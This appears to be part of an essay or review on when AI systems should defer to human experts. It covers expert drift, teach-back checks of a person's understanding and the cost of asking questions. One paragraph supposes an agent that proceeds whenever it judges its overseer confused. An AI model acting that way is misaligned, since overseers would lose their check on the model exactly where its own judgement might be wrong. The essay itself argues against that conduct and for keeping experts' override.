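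An error in estimating the human's accuracy does harm only if it changes who decides. If a radiologist is right 85 percent of the time and the model 80 percent, overestimating the radiologist at 99 percent changes nothing, but an estimate of 75 percent gives the case to the model and lowers accuracy by five points. Nalisnick and colleagues prove more generally that the rejector, the component that decides whether to defer, has to be precise enough to pick out the cases where the human does better. This becomes harder as the human's knowledge gets more specialised, and in the extreme the system would have to model the expert's judgement so fully that it might hardly need the expert.

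The requirement can become impossible to meet when the human has information that the system lacks. Suppose a doctor reads scans correctly 95 percent of the time for the half of patients they have treated for years, and 65 percent of the time for the rest. The model is right 85 percent of the time for both groups, and the scans don't show which patients the doctor knows. Because the doctor is right 80 percent of the time overall, the model never defers, and the team's accuracy is 85 percent. It would be 90 percent if the doctor read the scans of familiar patients and the model read the others. The system could close that gap by asking whether the doctor knows the patient, but not by using more scans.

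Handing over the whole decision can also waste information when the machine and the expert each have only part of it. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a task in which the machine receives one of two clues and the expert receives the other. If each clue is a coin toss and the right answer depends on both, either party alone is right half the time, and so is any rule for choosing between them. Asking the expert for the missing clue gives the right answer every time. However, when Nalisnick and colleagues combined a model's judgements with those of people who had seen the same images, the combination could count the same evidence twice, and the best-calibrated model never produced the best team.

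A person's reliability also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7 percent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. Most deferral systems treat an expert's accuracy as fixed. Mou and colleagues built one that accounts for time and the expert's recent results, and tested it on sorting images with simulated experts whose accuracy varied like that of three real annotators. It raised the combined accuracy of system and expert by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. The gains were similar with the annotators' recorded answers, though the gain for one annotator was too small to distinguish from chance.

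Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern over a session. Removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points, although feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern. The system also gets feedback only on cases it passes to the expert, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it has no evidence of when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

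Language models may not weigh such evidence fairly. In an experiment adapted from research on people, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) gave models ten predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the real outcomes, and had them bet $100 on the better predictor. The models' biases were inconsistent.

### When the decision belongs to the person

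All of these methods depend on there being a right answer and pick whoever is more likely to give it, so they don't suit many decisions. A patient who refuses an operation may understand the risks less well than the surgeon, but the decision is still the patient's. Someone may delete their own photographs for a reason they don't want to share. In such cases, a low estimate of the person's understanding is a reason for the assistant to explain before they decide, but it doesn't give the assistant authority to decide for them.

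The estimate still matters, because a choice based on a misunderstanding may not be the one the person meant to make. If a user wants to delete their photographs because they wrongly believe there is a backup, respecting their choice includes telling them there isn't one. If they know this and still want to go ahead, further questions about their competence are irrelevant. The right to delete their own photographs doesn't necessarily give them the right to delete a shared database.

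A similar argument applies to overseers, although their authority comes from their role. If an agent went ahead whenever it judged its overseer confused, it would remove the overseer's check in the cases where its own judgement might be wrong. Mou and colleagues raise this risk about their own system, which takes over more cases from an expert it rates as unreliable. They say that experts should remain able to override it. They also warn that employers could use its records of an expert's accuracy to monitor individual workers.

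### Asking people to say it back

Before acting for someone, an assistant often needs to know that they understand what they are agreeing to. If acting on an uninformed "yes" would be 99 times as bad as giving an unneeded explanation, the assistant should act only when it is at least 99% sure that the person understands. In practice, approvals are too weak as evidence to make it that sure, but two right answers to good questions would be enough.

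Medicine has a routine for this, called teach-back. *Teach-back* is also the title of a systematic review of the method, and the review cites a study in which 77 percent of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, while only 57 percent of patients could recall it correctly. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* sets out the steps:

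1. The clinician explains something new.
2. The clinician says that the aim is to make sure the two of them have communicated well.
3. The patient repeats what they understood.
4. The clinician corrects any mistakes, adapts the explanation and checks again, as many times as necessary.

It is harder to guess a correct restatement than to say "yes", and a wrong restatement shows what to correct. But a patient can repeat a sentence without understanding it, especially a few seconds after hearing it. An assistant has the same problem with a user who copies its last message. It could reduce this problem by asking about a case its explanation didn't mention. Before deleting a folder, for example, it might ask the user what will happen to files changed since the last backup.

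Evidence that teach-back improves later outcomes is mixed. *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back* tested it on a telephone health service. In this design, groups start using a method at different times, in random order, so that researchers can separate its effect from other changes over the same period. Callers' ratings improved during the trial, but much of the improvement was part of a general trend. Teach-back had no independent effect on the main outcome, whether callers had enough information to manage their health. Callers with inadequate health literacy benefited on other measures, including confidence about what to do and knowing what steps to take. These measures recorded callers' own perceptions, so they are weak evidence of how much callers understood.

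### Whether the questions are worth the trouble

Many people who want an answer will find it tiresome and a waste of time if an assistant quizzes them first. Being quizzed may also insult them, particularly if they are experts or if others have often assumed they wouldn't understand.

The telephone trial relied on callers' perceptions, which is an advantage when assessing condescension, because that objection is about how people feel. Callers with inadequate health literacy, who might have had most reason to feel talked down to, were more likely to feel listened to and helped to understand. The trial found no harms to callers or nurses. The opening statement in the surgical version may also reduce stigma, because it presents the check as a test of the communication, not the patient. But those callers had rung a nurse for advice. A programmer who gets a similar question from a coding tool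 twenty times a day could react very differently, and the trial provides no evidence about that situation.

The burden of asking can be small. Cao and Huang's method for judging expertise needed little more than one question on average, and some of the simulated users in its training could refuse demanding questions. But asking less can also lower performance. *LHAW* (2026) varied what Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told about the person it could consult. The model passed 64.9 percent of the checkpoints in its tasks when that person was a supervisor waiting to help, and 56 percent when it was an executive whose time was expensive. Questions to the executive helped more, by 0.13 points each compared with 0.09, so the model had become more selective, but it had also skipped questions that would have helped.

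The objection is strongest where the estimate is high or little is at stake. At p = 0.97, with m at 9 and e at 1, skipping the explanation has an expected loss of 0.27, so even a perfect question couldn't reduce the loss by more than that, and asking it would be a nuisance. An assistant can often avoid the question by offering an optional explanation, which makes e very small. That works less well for people who wrongly think they understand, since they see no reason to read it.

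Condescension is hardest to avoid when an assistant decides whom to ask. If it questions only the users whose spelling or background suggests little education, it will insult some people who know the subject and miss others who write fluently but don't know it. Before an action where a mistake would be serious, it could ask everyone the same question, just as clinicians can use teach-back with every patient before surgery. Experts would occasionally lose a few seconds answering, but nobody would feel singled out.
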